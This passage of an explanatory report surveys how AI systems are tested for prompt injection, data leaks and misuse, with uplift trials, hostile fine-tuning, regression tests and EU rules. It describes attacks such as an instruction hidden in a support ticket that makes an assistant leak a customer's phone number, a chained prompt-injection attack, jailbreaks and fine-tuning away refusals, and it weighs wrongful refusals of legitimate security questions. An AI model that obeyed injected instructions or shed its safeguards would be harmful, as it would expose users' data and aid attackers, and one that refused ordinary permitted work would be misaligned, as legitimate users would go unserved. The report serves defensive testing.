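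The conditions favoured the model. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within five hours and disconnect the affected machines. A setup error also gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a company's network.

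Even so, the result is strong evidence of dangerous ability. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical for cybersecurity. It also makes the safeguard tests much more important, because an attacker who jailbreaks either model could now use it to carry out an intrusion, not just to get advice. AISI could make the next range more informative by adding defenders who respond to alarms.

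### A trial with 153 novices

A model can't grow cells or handle a pipette, so a simulation reveals little about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better merely because its members are more talented.

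Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research as a safe substitute for a dangerous one. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

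One group of 76 people could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had first received four hours of training in how to use such models. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

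The trial mainly measured whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the work.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

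The models didn't help more partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

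The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from using AI. The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect, such as turning most novices into competent virologists.

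The trial also can't show that today's models are safe. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Trained biologists might get more from the same models because they can recognise a bad answer. But the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials. The trial didn't test whether a model makes that easier. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of the funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

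### What a fair uplift study needs

Hong and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a meaningful uplift for novices. The US government is now trying to establish common practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft from CAISSI, SP 2400-801, on 24 November and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now have to use in place of "AI", according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The term covers ordinary AI systems, not only machines more intelligent than people. The document is still a draft, so it can't yet serve as a standard for judging finished studies.

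The 2025 trial illustrates some of the problems that any such guidance has to deal with. One is size. Suppose 6.6 per cent of people can complete a task without AI, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of noticing if a model doubles this to 13.2 per cent. By the usual formula (with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm) they need:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320 people in each group

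That is about four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. An easier task would require fewer people, but success at it would be weaker evidence of the real danger. Recording each intermediate step is a useful compromise, because it shows how far people got even when hardly anyone finished.

Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. Hong and colleagues blocked known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI. Keeping comparison groups from using AI will become harder.

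Comparing a new model with having no AI may also become less realistic. An attacker in late 2026 can already download capable models, so a new release adds risk only if it helps more than those do. But comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change. If three successive models each make success 1.3 times as likely as the one before, none of them looks alarming, yet success becomes about 2.2 times as likely as it was before the first of the three. A study could avoid this by making both comparisons, but it would need to recruit a third group.

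### Scoring refusals and wrongful refusals together

Like prompt injection tests, safeguard tests must check that the model is still useful, so they need to include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones and count wrongful refusals as failures.

Distinguishing legitimate requests from malicious ones matters particularly in cybersecurity because defenders and criminals ask for many of the same things. A port scanner, for example, looks for open connections on a network, which a security team can close or a criminal can use to get in. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI tries to tell the two kinds of request apart. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need it.

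Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. They first judge how harmful the request is, without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer can make a bad request look innocent. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working program brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to choose a target and doesn't have to write the program. The graders consider the whole conversation because everything the user has by the end of it matters.

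The two scores together determine whether the model failed and how badly:

| Request | The model refuses | The model explains a method | The model supplies a working attack tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defensive question | Failure (wrongful refusal) | Usually fine | Can be a failure |
| An attack on a named victim | Correct | Failure | Critical failure |

Scale also writes four versions of requests about the same topic, from harmless to harmful, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This catches models that react to alarming words such as "ransomware" and ignore what the user wants to do.

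Oathout and colleagues call the score for the answer "capability uplift", but it differs from the measure in the laboratory trial. A grader estimates it from the text, and nobody checks whether people with the answer do better than people without it.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts. Another language model judged the answers and recorded a violation if an answer served an attack and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two models were below 1 per cent.

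The gap between 44 and 1 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. But an answer counts as a violation only if the model complies with the request and is capable of helping, so the test partly mixes up compliance and capability, which safeguard and capability tests are supposed to measure separately. A model could get a low score by refusing or by giving vague, incompetent answers. The violation rate also doesn't measure whether the two best models refuse too many legitimate requests.

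The test is also narrower than Scale itself recommends. Each prompt was a single message, whereas Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code, with human experts judging what it builds. An agent that can run its code can correct its mistakes, so testing with single messages may understate the danger.

How strict a model should be depends on who is asking and how much harm an answer could do. Suppose a service receives 10,000 security questions, of which 100 are malicious. A strict version of the model refuses 99 per cent of the malicious questions and 10 per cent of the legitimate ones, so it answers one malicious question and refuses 990 legitimate ones. A looser version refuses 90 per cent of the malicious questions and 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, so it answers ten malicious questions and refuses 99 legitimate ones. If the questions are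 about port scanners, the looser version is probably better, because attackers could easily find the information elsewhere. If they are about making a nerve agent, the strict version is better, because few people have a good reason to ask for the details and one success could be a catastrophe.

The imaginary broadband company can apply the same method on a small scale. Its model should tell a customer how to list the devices on their own home network, but not how to do this secretly on a neighbour's. The company could write 200 such pairs of requests and count both kinds of mistake before and after it fine-tunes the model. It doesn't need to run its own laboratory trial and can look for the original developer's capability results instead.

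### Open-weight models after hostile fine-tuning

Testing whether an open-weight model refuses harmful requests reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it, because anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning the model. Filters and account checks that run on the developer's computers don't help when the attacker runs the model on their own. An attacker might also fine-tune the model to be better at a harmful task. The developer therefore needs to test a version altered in these ways before release.

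These tests have become more urgent as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 cyber tasks. In early 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The gap is wider on cyber ranges, and AISI cautions that the trend doesn't indicate whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. If they do, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could eventually be available without enforceable safeguards.

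Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how capable a well-resourced attacker could make them in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in both areas. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. They then gave the altered models the same capability tests as other leading models.

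Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biological ability available to the public from open-weight models, but not substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The method is a clear improvement on testing the model only as released, but the conclusion is less secure because it depends on which models OpenAI chose for comparison. OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and close their accounts, so a slightly less capable open-weight model could still be more useful to an attacker. Comparing the model with other open-weight models has the same weakness as comparing each new model only with the last, because many small increases can add up. OpenAI was also limited to the training methods it had in 2025, while attackers can work on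 the same weights for years with better methods.

Testers should report how much effort they put into a test like this, including the amount of training data and computing. "The model resisted fine-tuning" means little if they stopped after an afternoon. It is more useful to report how the model's dangerous ability changes with the amount of hostile training, so that a developer can estimate the resources an attacker would need.

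### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can make hostile fine-tuning harder by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first filtered out documents about topics that could help someone create a biological threat. They trained the others on the unfiltered data for comparison.

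The filtered models knew much less about these topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly as much as 2,000 long books. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few dozen steps of hostile training. This is probably because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to make it accessible again, but has to teach a filtered model the subject.

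Filtering during data collection therefore changes what testers have to measure at release. They can expect to remove an ordinary open-weight model's refusals quickly and then measure its knowledge, but for a filtered model they have to measure how much material and training it takes to put the missing knowledge back. A developer that waits for the release tests before considering a filter would have to repeat pretraining to use one.

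However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. An attacker could supply it by connecting the model to a search tool. A developer that tested its filtered model only with closed-book questions would overestimate the model's safety, so it should also run the capability tests with search switched on.

The experiment also used small models, tested knowledge that stands in for dangerous expertise, and included no laboratory trial. A larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is probably less suitable for cybersecurity, because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge, which its developer wants to keep.

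## How are the three kinds of testing run as one programme?

Prompt injection tests, leak tests and misuse tests need different skills, so a large company may give them to different teams. But a single attack can involve more than one of these areas. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which Microsoft's red team combined several weaknesses in one application and obtained private user data.

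### How small weaknesses combine

The testers began with prompts in a language rare in training data, which helped them identify functions (small programs) inside the application. They then used a prompt injection to make the model write a script that ran those functions. They executed the script and got the data. They wrote all the prompts by hand, without software to optimise the attack.

A team looking only for its own kind of failure could easily have dismissed each step, because the name of a function is not personal data and a script does nothing until somebody runs it. A privacy team that searched the model's weights for memorised records would probably have found nothing wrong, because the data seems to have come from the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say that any team had missed this attack, so the case shows how such a gap could arise but not how often it does.

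CSET (2025) also found, at a workshop on AI testing, that most red teams examine a model in isolation, although some faults appear only when an application exchanges data with a search engine or other online services. Microsoft's team, by contrast, has mostly tested whole products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, only 24 per cent of the products were models on their own. The rest were applications and features (45 per cent), plugins (16 per cent) and copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants, 15 per cent).

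Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a possible harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it. For the email assistant, the harm might be a leaked customer list. An outsider could hide instructions in an email, a thief could log in with a stolen password, or an employee could ask an innocent question and get an answer that reveals too much. Prompt injection testers, penetration testers and privacy testers would each think of one of these routes. If they work from the same list of harms, they can see which routes nobody is testing and which weaknesses an attacker could combine.

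Microsoft did something similar for Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on the web. It mapped prompt injection and privacy risks together, tried realistic attacks, added several layers of protection and released the feature as a preview first.

A joint programme still needs specialists. Bullwinkel and colleagues sometimes had to ask experts how dangerous an answer was, because neither they nor a language model could judge it. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can supply all the technical knowledge, languages and regional understanding that such tests need. Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is recruiting outside specialists to take part in its own operations.

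### A common record for every finding

Teams can combine their findings more easily if they record them in the same way. Microsoft's scheme for this has five parts. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers are imitating. The techniques are the testers' methods, including the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the resulting harm.

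Bullwinkel and colleagues filled in the scheme for the video-processing flaw and the automated scam mentioned earlier. They didn't fill it in for the combined attack, so the privacy column below is based on their short description of that attack.

| Part | Security finding | Privacy finding | Misuse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A video-processing application | An application that can run code | A leading language model |
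| Actor | A hostile user | An attacker who wants user data | A scammer |
| Techniques | Scanning the application's services, then uploading a specially made file | Identifying internal functions, then using prompt injection to obtain a script | Jailbreaking the model, then connecting it to speech software |
| Weakness | An outdated component that can send requests to internal systems | A model that follows injected instructions, in an application that runs the resulting code | Too little safety training |
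| Impact | Access to internal systems | Loss of private user data | Financial loss or identity theft for the victim |

The last two rows are particularly useful for managing the work. The company can use the impact to decide how urgent a problem is and the weakness to decide who should fix it. If a security tester and a privacy tester both trace their findings to a model that follows instructions in documents, one team can work on both. Where possible, Microsoft also labels techniques with names from MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods, so that testers use the same name for the same technique.

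The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user. Microsoft's testers have played both, including users in distress who ask a chatbot for help. The scheme therefore also suits accidental leaks, such as the assistant that tells a curious colleague about somebody's medical leave. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked hard to extract it.

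The scheme has no field for how often an attack succeeds, which a company needs to know to compare risks. A tester could add the number of attempts and successes under the techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other teams adapt the scheme, since a single framework is often too restrictive.

In 2021 Microsoft's team concentrated on the security of applications. Since then it has increasingly looked for safety failures, by which the company means illegal or harmful content, but it still tests for stolen data, leaked passwords and other security problems. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

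Dividing the work into security and safety, as Microsoft does, leaves privacy without its own category. Data theft counts as security, but an assistant can also leak data by reciting a memorised address in reply to a customer's ordinary question. That leak fits neither category, because it involves no break-in and no offensive content. A company that divides the work this way should state who looks for such leaks.

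### From discovery to a permanent test

Suppose the broadband company gives its assistant a tool that searches old support tickets, so that it can see how staff solved similar faults. A tester hides an instruction in a new ticket, and the assistant's reply includes another customer's phone number. The company had removed personal details from the tickets it used for training, but the tool searches the originals.

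The tester first has to show that the result wasn't a fluke. She records the model version, the system prompt, the available documents and the exact text of the ticket, then repeats the attack 50 times. It works nine times, an attack success rate of 18 per cent. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 9 to 31 per cent, but the fault is clearly real.

This step is harder for harmful answers than for traditional security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers can usually reproduce and explain a traditional flaw, and can judge its severity fairly easily. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, they may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked or which similar prompts would work too. They may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. A company therefore needs a written policy on what counts as a failure before it can rate such findings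 consistently.

The phone number leak is severe because anyone who can send a ticket can carry out the attack, and the tool can search every customer's tickets. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) advises organisations to decide beforehand which results will block a release, require further review or start an emergency response.

The finding then needs an owner. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Zhou similarly wants organisations to state who designs, runs and reviews the tests, for example by separating the roles of developers, an independent quality team and subject experts. At the broadband company, the engineers who run the search tool should own this finding. If the company labelled it "privacy" and sent it to the privacy officer, it would reach someone who can't change the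 tool.

The engineers could train the model to ignore instructions in tickets, but this would only make the attack less likely to work, so they instead let the tool search only the cleaned tickets. They also add a filter that looks for phone numbers in the assistant's replies, in case the cleaning missed some. Microsoft also used two measures to fix its video-processing application. It updated the faulty component and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to internal resources, which would limit the damage if someone found another flaw in the component.

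For the retest, the tester repeats the original attack another 50 times, and it never works. If the success rate were still 18 per cent, this would happen in only about one in 20,000 such retests, so something has improved. But 50 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The tester should therefore try new versions of the attack and check directly that the search tool can no longer open the original tickets. She should also check that the assistant can still find useful repair notes and give customers the company's own phone number.

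One round of testing may not be enough. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can create new risks. For instance, storing every conversation for inspection would create another collection of personal data to protect.

Finally, the company turns the attack into a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. Zhou describes two stages in this process. Testers first explore the system freely for new attacks. They then select some of the successful ones, make them reproducible and add them to a permanent collection, along with tests of the system's most important functions. The company reruns the whole collection after any significant change to the model, the prompts or the document search.

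A conventional software test often checks for one exact output, but a language model may word a good answer differently each time. Zhou's tests therefore check whether the system breaks a rule, for example by revealing an invented customer's phone number or answering a question it should refuse. The company compares each new version's results with those of earlier versions.

The test must also run the attack enough times. If the phone number leak returned with its original 18 per cent success rate, a test that ran the attack once would miss it 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a test that ran it 20 times.

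Zhou drew the framework from earlier research, regulators' expectations and experience with an assistant in clinical research software. The design is sensible, but Zhou doesn't establish how many failures adopting it would prevent. A permanent collection of attacks becomes outdated, so Zhou recommends adding new ones regularly.

Software can make the last step much easier. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced a free tool, RAMPART, that turns red team findings and real incidents into repeatable tests. It covers attacks and failures that happen without an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Microsoft used the tool internally before releasing it, and the tests run automatically whenever a developer changes the code. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft's red team told IT Brew that testers can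 also use it to vary their simulated attacks, which should help keep tests from going stale.

### Findings from outside the company

CSET describes a red team exercise as a snapshot of a system under particular conditions. Customers will use the system in ways its testers never thought of, and outsiders will keep attacking it, so a company needs a way to receive and act on the problems other people find.

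A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* (2025) describes one that covered Microsoft's cloud services and its Copilot assistants. Researchers could submit flaws between 4 August and 4 October 2025, and severe ones earned a 50 per cent bonus. Microsoft would invite the most successful researchers to a hacking event at its headquarters the following spring. The $5 million was a maximum, and the previous edition had paid out $1.6 million.

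Companies also receive reports of flaws throughout the year. Microsoft processed more than 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center in 2025, though these covered all kinds of products, not just AI. The company also prepared incident response plans on 13 topics. Such plans matter because, if an AI assistant leaks data, engineers may need to switch off a tool, lawyers may need to decide whether to notify customers, and privacy staff may need to work out whose data got out.

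Bounties suit flaws that a researcher can demonstrate clearly, such as reading another customer's files. It is less obvious what to do with a prompt that sometimes makes a model insult people or give dangerous advice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-4, quotes a participant at one of its workshops who still found it unclear where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional security flaw.

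The problem is worse when the same flaw affects several companies. A jailbreak may work on models from different developers and on hundreds of products built with them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), cited by Rao and colleagues, found that there was no central organisation to receive reports and no infrastructure for acting together on serious flaws. The person who finds a jailbreak therefore has to work out whom to tell, and a company that receives the report may have no easy way to warn the others.

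Developers can also learn from real cases of misuse. Microsoft's 2026 report describes how its Digital Crimes Unit worked with police in several countries in 2025 to break up a technical support scam that used AI to target older people. Investigators can see what criminals actually do, which may be much simpler than the attacks a red team invents. Testers can then recreate the scammers' requests and check whether a model would still help. But these cases include only misuse that someone noticed, so they are a poor guide to how much misuse there is.

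### Gaps in monitoring

Rao and colleagues based their NIST report on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works to its effects on society, and lists what practitioners find difficult about each. Rao and colleagues gathered opinions and existing evidence but didn't measure how often monitoring fails, so the report is more useful for identifying problems than for ranking them.

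Some gaps come from the way companies share the work. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the deploying firm watches for problems and reports back. The deploying firm may know little about the model's training data or what another supplier does with its data. Employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. If the broadband company's assistant began to leak information, the company might not understand the cause of the complaints it received, and the developer, which understands the model, would never hear about them.

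The records can be scattered because an agent may use a model on one company's computers, a search tool on another's and a customer database on a third's, each with its own log. After an attack like the one on Microsoft's application, investigators would need to match entries from all three logs to reconstruct what happened. Workshop participants also said it was often unclear what an organisation should do after detecting something unusual.

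Participants said that many organisations don't check for misuse that breaks their terms of service, such as fine-tuning models to produce child sexual abuse material. Developers of open-weight models can see very little of what happens to downloaded copies. Rao and colleagues found no settled way for a firm to tell other firms that a criminal group is using its model. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants worried that these records depend too much on what the news media covers.

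Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. Monitoring costs money, and a published incident can embarrass the firm or expose it to a lawsuit. Some workshop participants complained about a lack of incentives to report incidents, a problem that better software won't solve. Incident reporting laws are one possible remedy.

### When one goal gets in the way of another

A company needs detailed records to catch misuse, but those records can harm its users' privacy. Someone who asks a model to write one convincing letter from a bank may have a good reason, but probably doesn't if they ask for a thousand from 20 accounts. The company can see this pattern only if it keeps the conversations, or at least some information about them, long enough to connect the accounts. Those records may also contain details of other people's illnesses, debts and family problems.

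Removing names from logs doesn't fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that the times and details of an agent's actions could help an outsider identify its user. They also report that sharing logs without users' consent may be illegal, and that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Anthropic's Clio finds general patterns in how people use AI without showing individual conversations. For example, it might show that scam letters were becoming more common without showing who was writing them. Its designers acknowledge that more privacy means less detail, and that the tool can't establish what a user really intended.

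The usual compromise is to mask personal details, limit who can read the logs and delete them after a fixed period. Zhou suggests testing that the logs hide or leave out sensitive content but still contain enough about the prompts, outputs and model versions for someone to investigate an incident. The broadband company could do this by staging an attack that involves an invented customer. The masking has failed if the customer's address appears in the log, and it has removed too much if a colleague who has only the log can't work out how the attack happened.

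Training a model to resist attacks can also make it leak more about its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) studied image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can defend against this by training the classifier to give the same answer for a training picture and every slightly altered version of it. This gives each training picture more influence on the model, which could make it easier to tell whether a given picture was in the training data.

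Song and colleagues tested six such defences with membership inference attacks, and all six increased the risk. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent, so random guessing scores zero and an attacker who is always right scores 100 per cent. Compared with an undefended model, the advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on a set of face photographs, 3.5 times as large on everyday objects and animals, and twice as large on clothing pictures.

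A very simple attack helps explain the result. Suppose half the pictures an attacker tests were in the training data, and he guesses that a picture was in it whenever the model classifies the picture correctly. His advantage is then the model's accuracy on training pictures minus its accuracy on new ones:

| Model for objects and animals | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Attacker's advantage |
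|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| Trained to resist altered pictures | 99% | 87% | 12 points |

The defended model is harder to fool, but its behaviour differs more between pictures it has seen before and new ones. Song and colleagues' attacks did better than this simple one because they also used information such as the model's confidence.

Training a language model to resist prompt injection may not have the same effect. Image classifiers normally go through their training images many times, whereas a language model may see most of its pretraining text only once. Developers can also write prompt injection examples about invented people, so that a model that memorised them would reveal nothing private. Still, all six defences made the models leak more, which is a good reason to repeat the leak tests after any training meant to improve security. Song and colleagues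 also looked at two possible remedies: making the model's confidence scores less extreme, and limiting how closely it fits its training data.

Refusals can get in the way of legitimate security work. For example, Microsoft's red team has software called PyRIT that can use one language model to write jailbreaks against another. The team uses "uncensored" versions of powerful models such as GPT-4 for this. A model that refused every request to write a jailbreak would be safer in a criminal's hands but useless for this testing. Most companies don't have Microsoft's access to unrestricted models, so strict refusals could leave them less able to test their own products.

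Counting wrongful refusals as failures, as Scale AI does, reveals this problem but doesn't determine how strict a model should be. A common answer is to give verified security professionals a version that refuses less. This protects the public without blocking defenders, as long as the verification works. It also creates a privacy risk, because the provider has to collect proof of people's identities and jobs, and a security risk, because a criminal who steals a verified account gets the less restricted model. Testers should therefore run the misuse tests from both ordinary and verified accounts, and try to take over a verified account.

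## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few companies have a legal duty to run the tests described so far. The European Union's AI Act requires testing by developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. NIST, the UK government and the European standards body ETSI offer advice. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains when the GDPR applies to a model.

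| Instrument | Whom it covers | Failures covered | When it calls for tests | Law or advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Mainly misuse, and other failures that could cause harm on a large scale | Sets a general duty to evaluate | Law |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Providers of those models that sign it | Mainly misuse, plus theft of the model | During development, before release and after important changes | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
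| State laws of California, New York and Illinois | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Mainly catastrophic misuse | Leave the choice of tests to the developer | Law |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Mainly original developers | Misuse | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Draft advice |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Firms that build or buy models and AI systems | Security | During development, and after release to find new weaknesses | Advice |
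| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers, operators and data custodians | Security, including some data leaks | Before release and after major updates | Advice |
| GDPR, with Opinion 28/2024 | Organisations of any size that handle personal data | Privacy | Regular tests of security measures; leak tests to support a claim that a model is anonymous | Law, with an official interpretation |

### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

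The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. The lower level covers documentation and copyright, and applies to models trained with at least about 10²³ arithmetic operations (CSET, 2025). Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

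Article 55, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing (red teaming). The article doesn't prescribe particular attacks or a maximum success rate for them.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said it would not sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

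According to the Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore goes too far in writing that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is obeying the law.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always assess four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large numbers of people, and loss of human control over the model. Privacy is only one example in a longer list of risks to consider, so a company might follow the chapter without running a canary test. On security, the chapter deals mainly with theft of the model's weights, though it also calls for checks for tampering with the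 training data. Prompt injection is not one of the four risks, but it would matter under the chapter if hijacking a model could cause one of them.

### When companies must test again

Signatories run light evaluations, which can be automated, throughout a model's life. They choose, and have to justify, the points that trigger an evaluation, such as a certain amount of training compute, the end of a development stage or access to a new tool.

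Before putting the model on the EU market, the provider carries out a full assessment. It identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable under criteria it has already written down. If the risks are too high, the provider adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The full assessment includes both misuse tests described earlier. Testers must put at least as much effort into bringing out the model's dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must also test how well its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

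A company has to repeat the assessment if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, a new tool, a new use, a serious incident or a near miss could each be such a reason. If the company changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Progress in testing can also be a reason to reassess a model. If a new automated attacker defeats a model that withstood an older attacker, the company should reassess it, because the evidence for its safety is much weaker even though the model hasn't changed.

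A signatory must also send updated reports on its most capable models at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It can skip a model's update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To meet that last condition, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm.

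This exemption spares companies from repeating expensive tests on weaker models, but some reference models may have had much less testing than the Code now requires. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

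### Outside evaluators

The chapter also requires evaluations by qualified outsiders who don't depend on the company financially or operationally. Companies must give these evaluators enough time, information and computing power, and suitable access to the model. This can include access to a version with few or no safeguards, since outsiders usually can't switch safeguards off themselves.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model counts as similarly safe or safer. The second is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

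Once a model is on the market, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The public may still learn little from companies' safety reports. CSET points out that companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office gets the reports themselves, normally without redactions.

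### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

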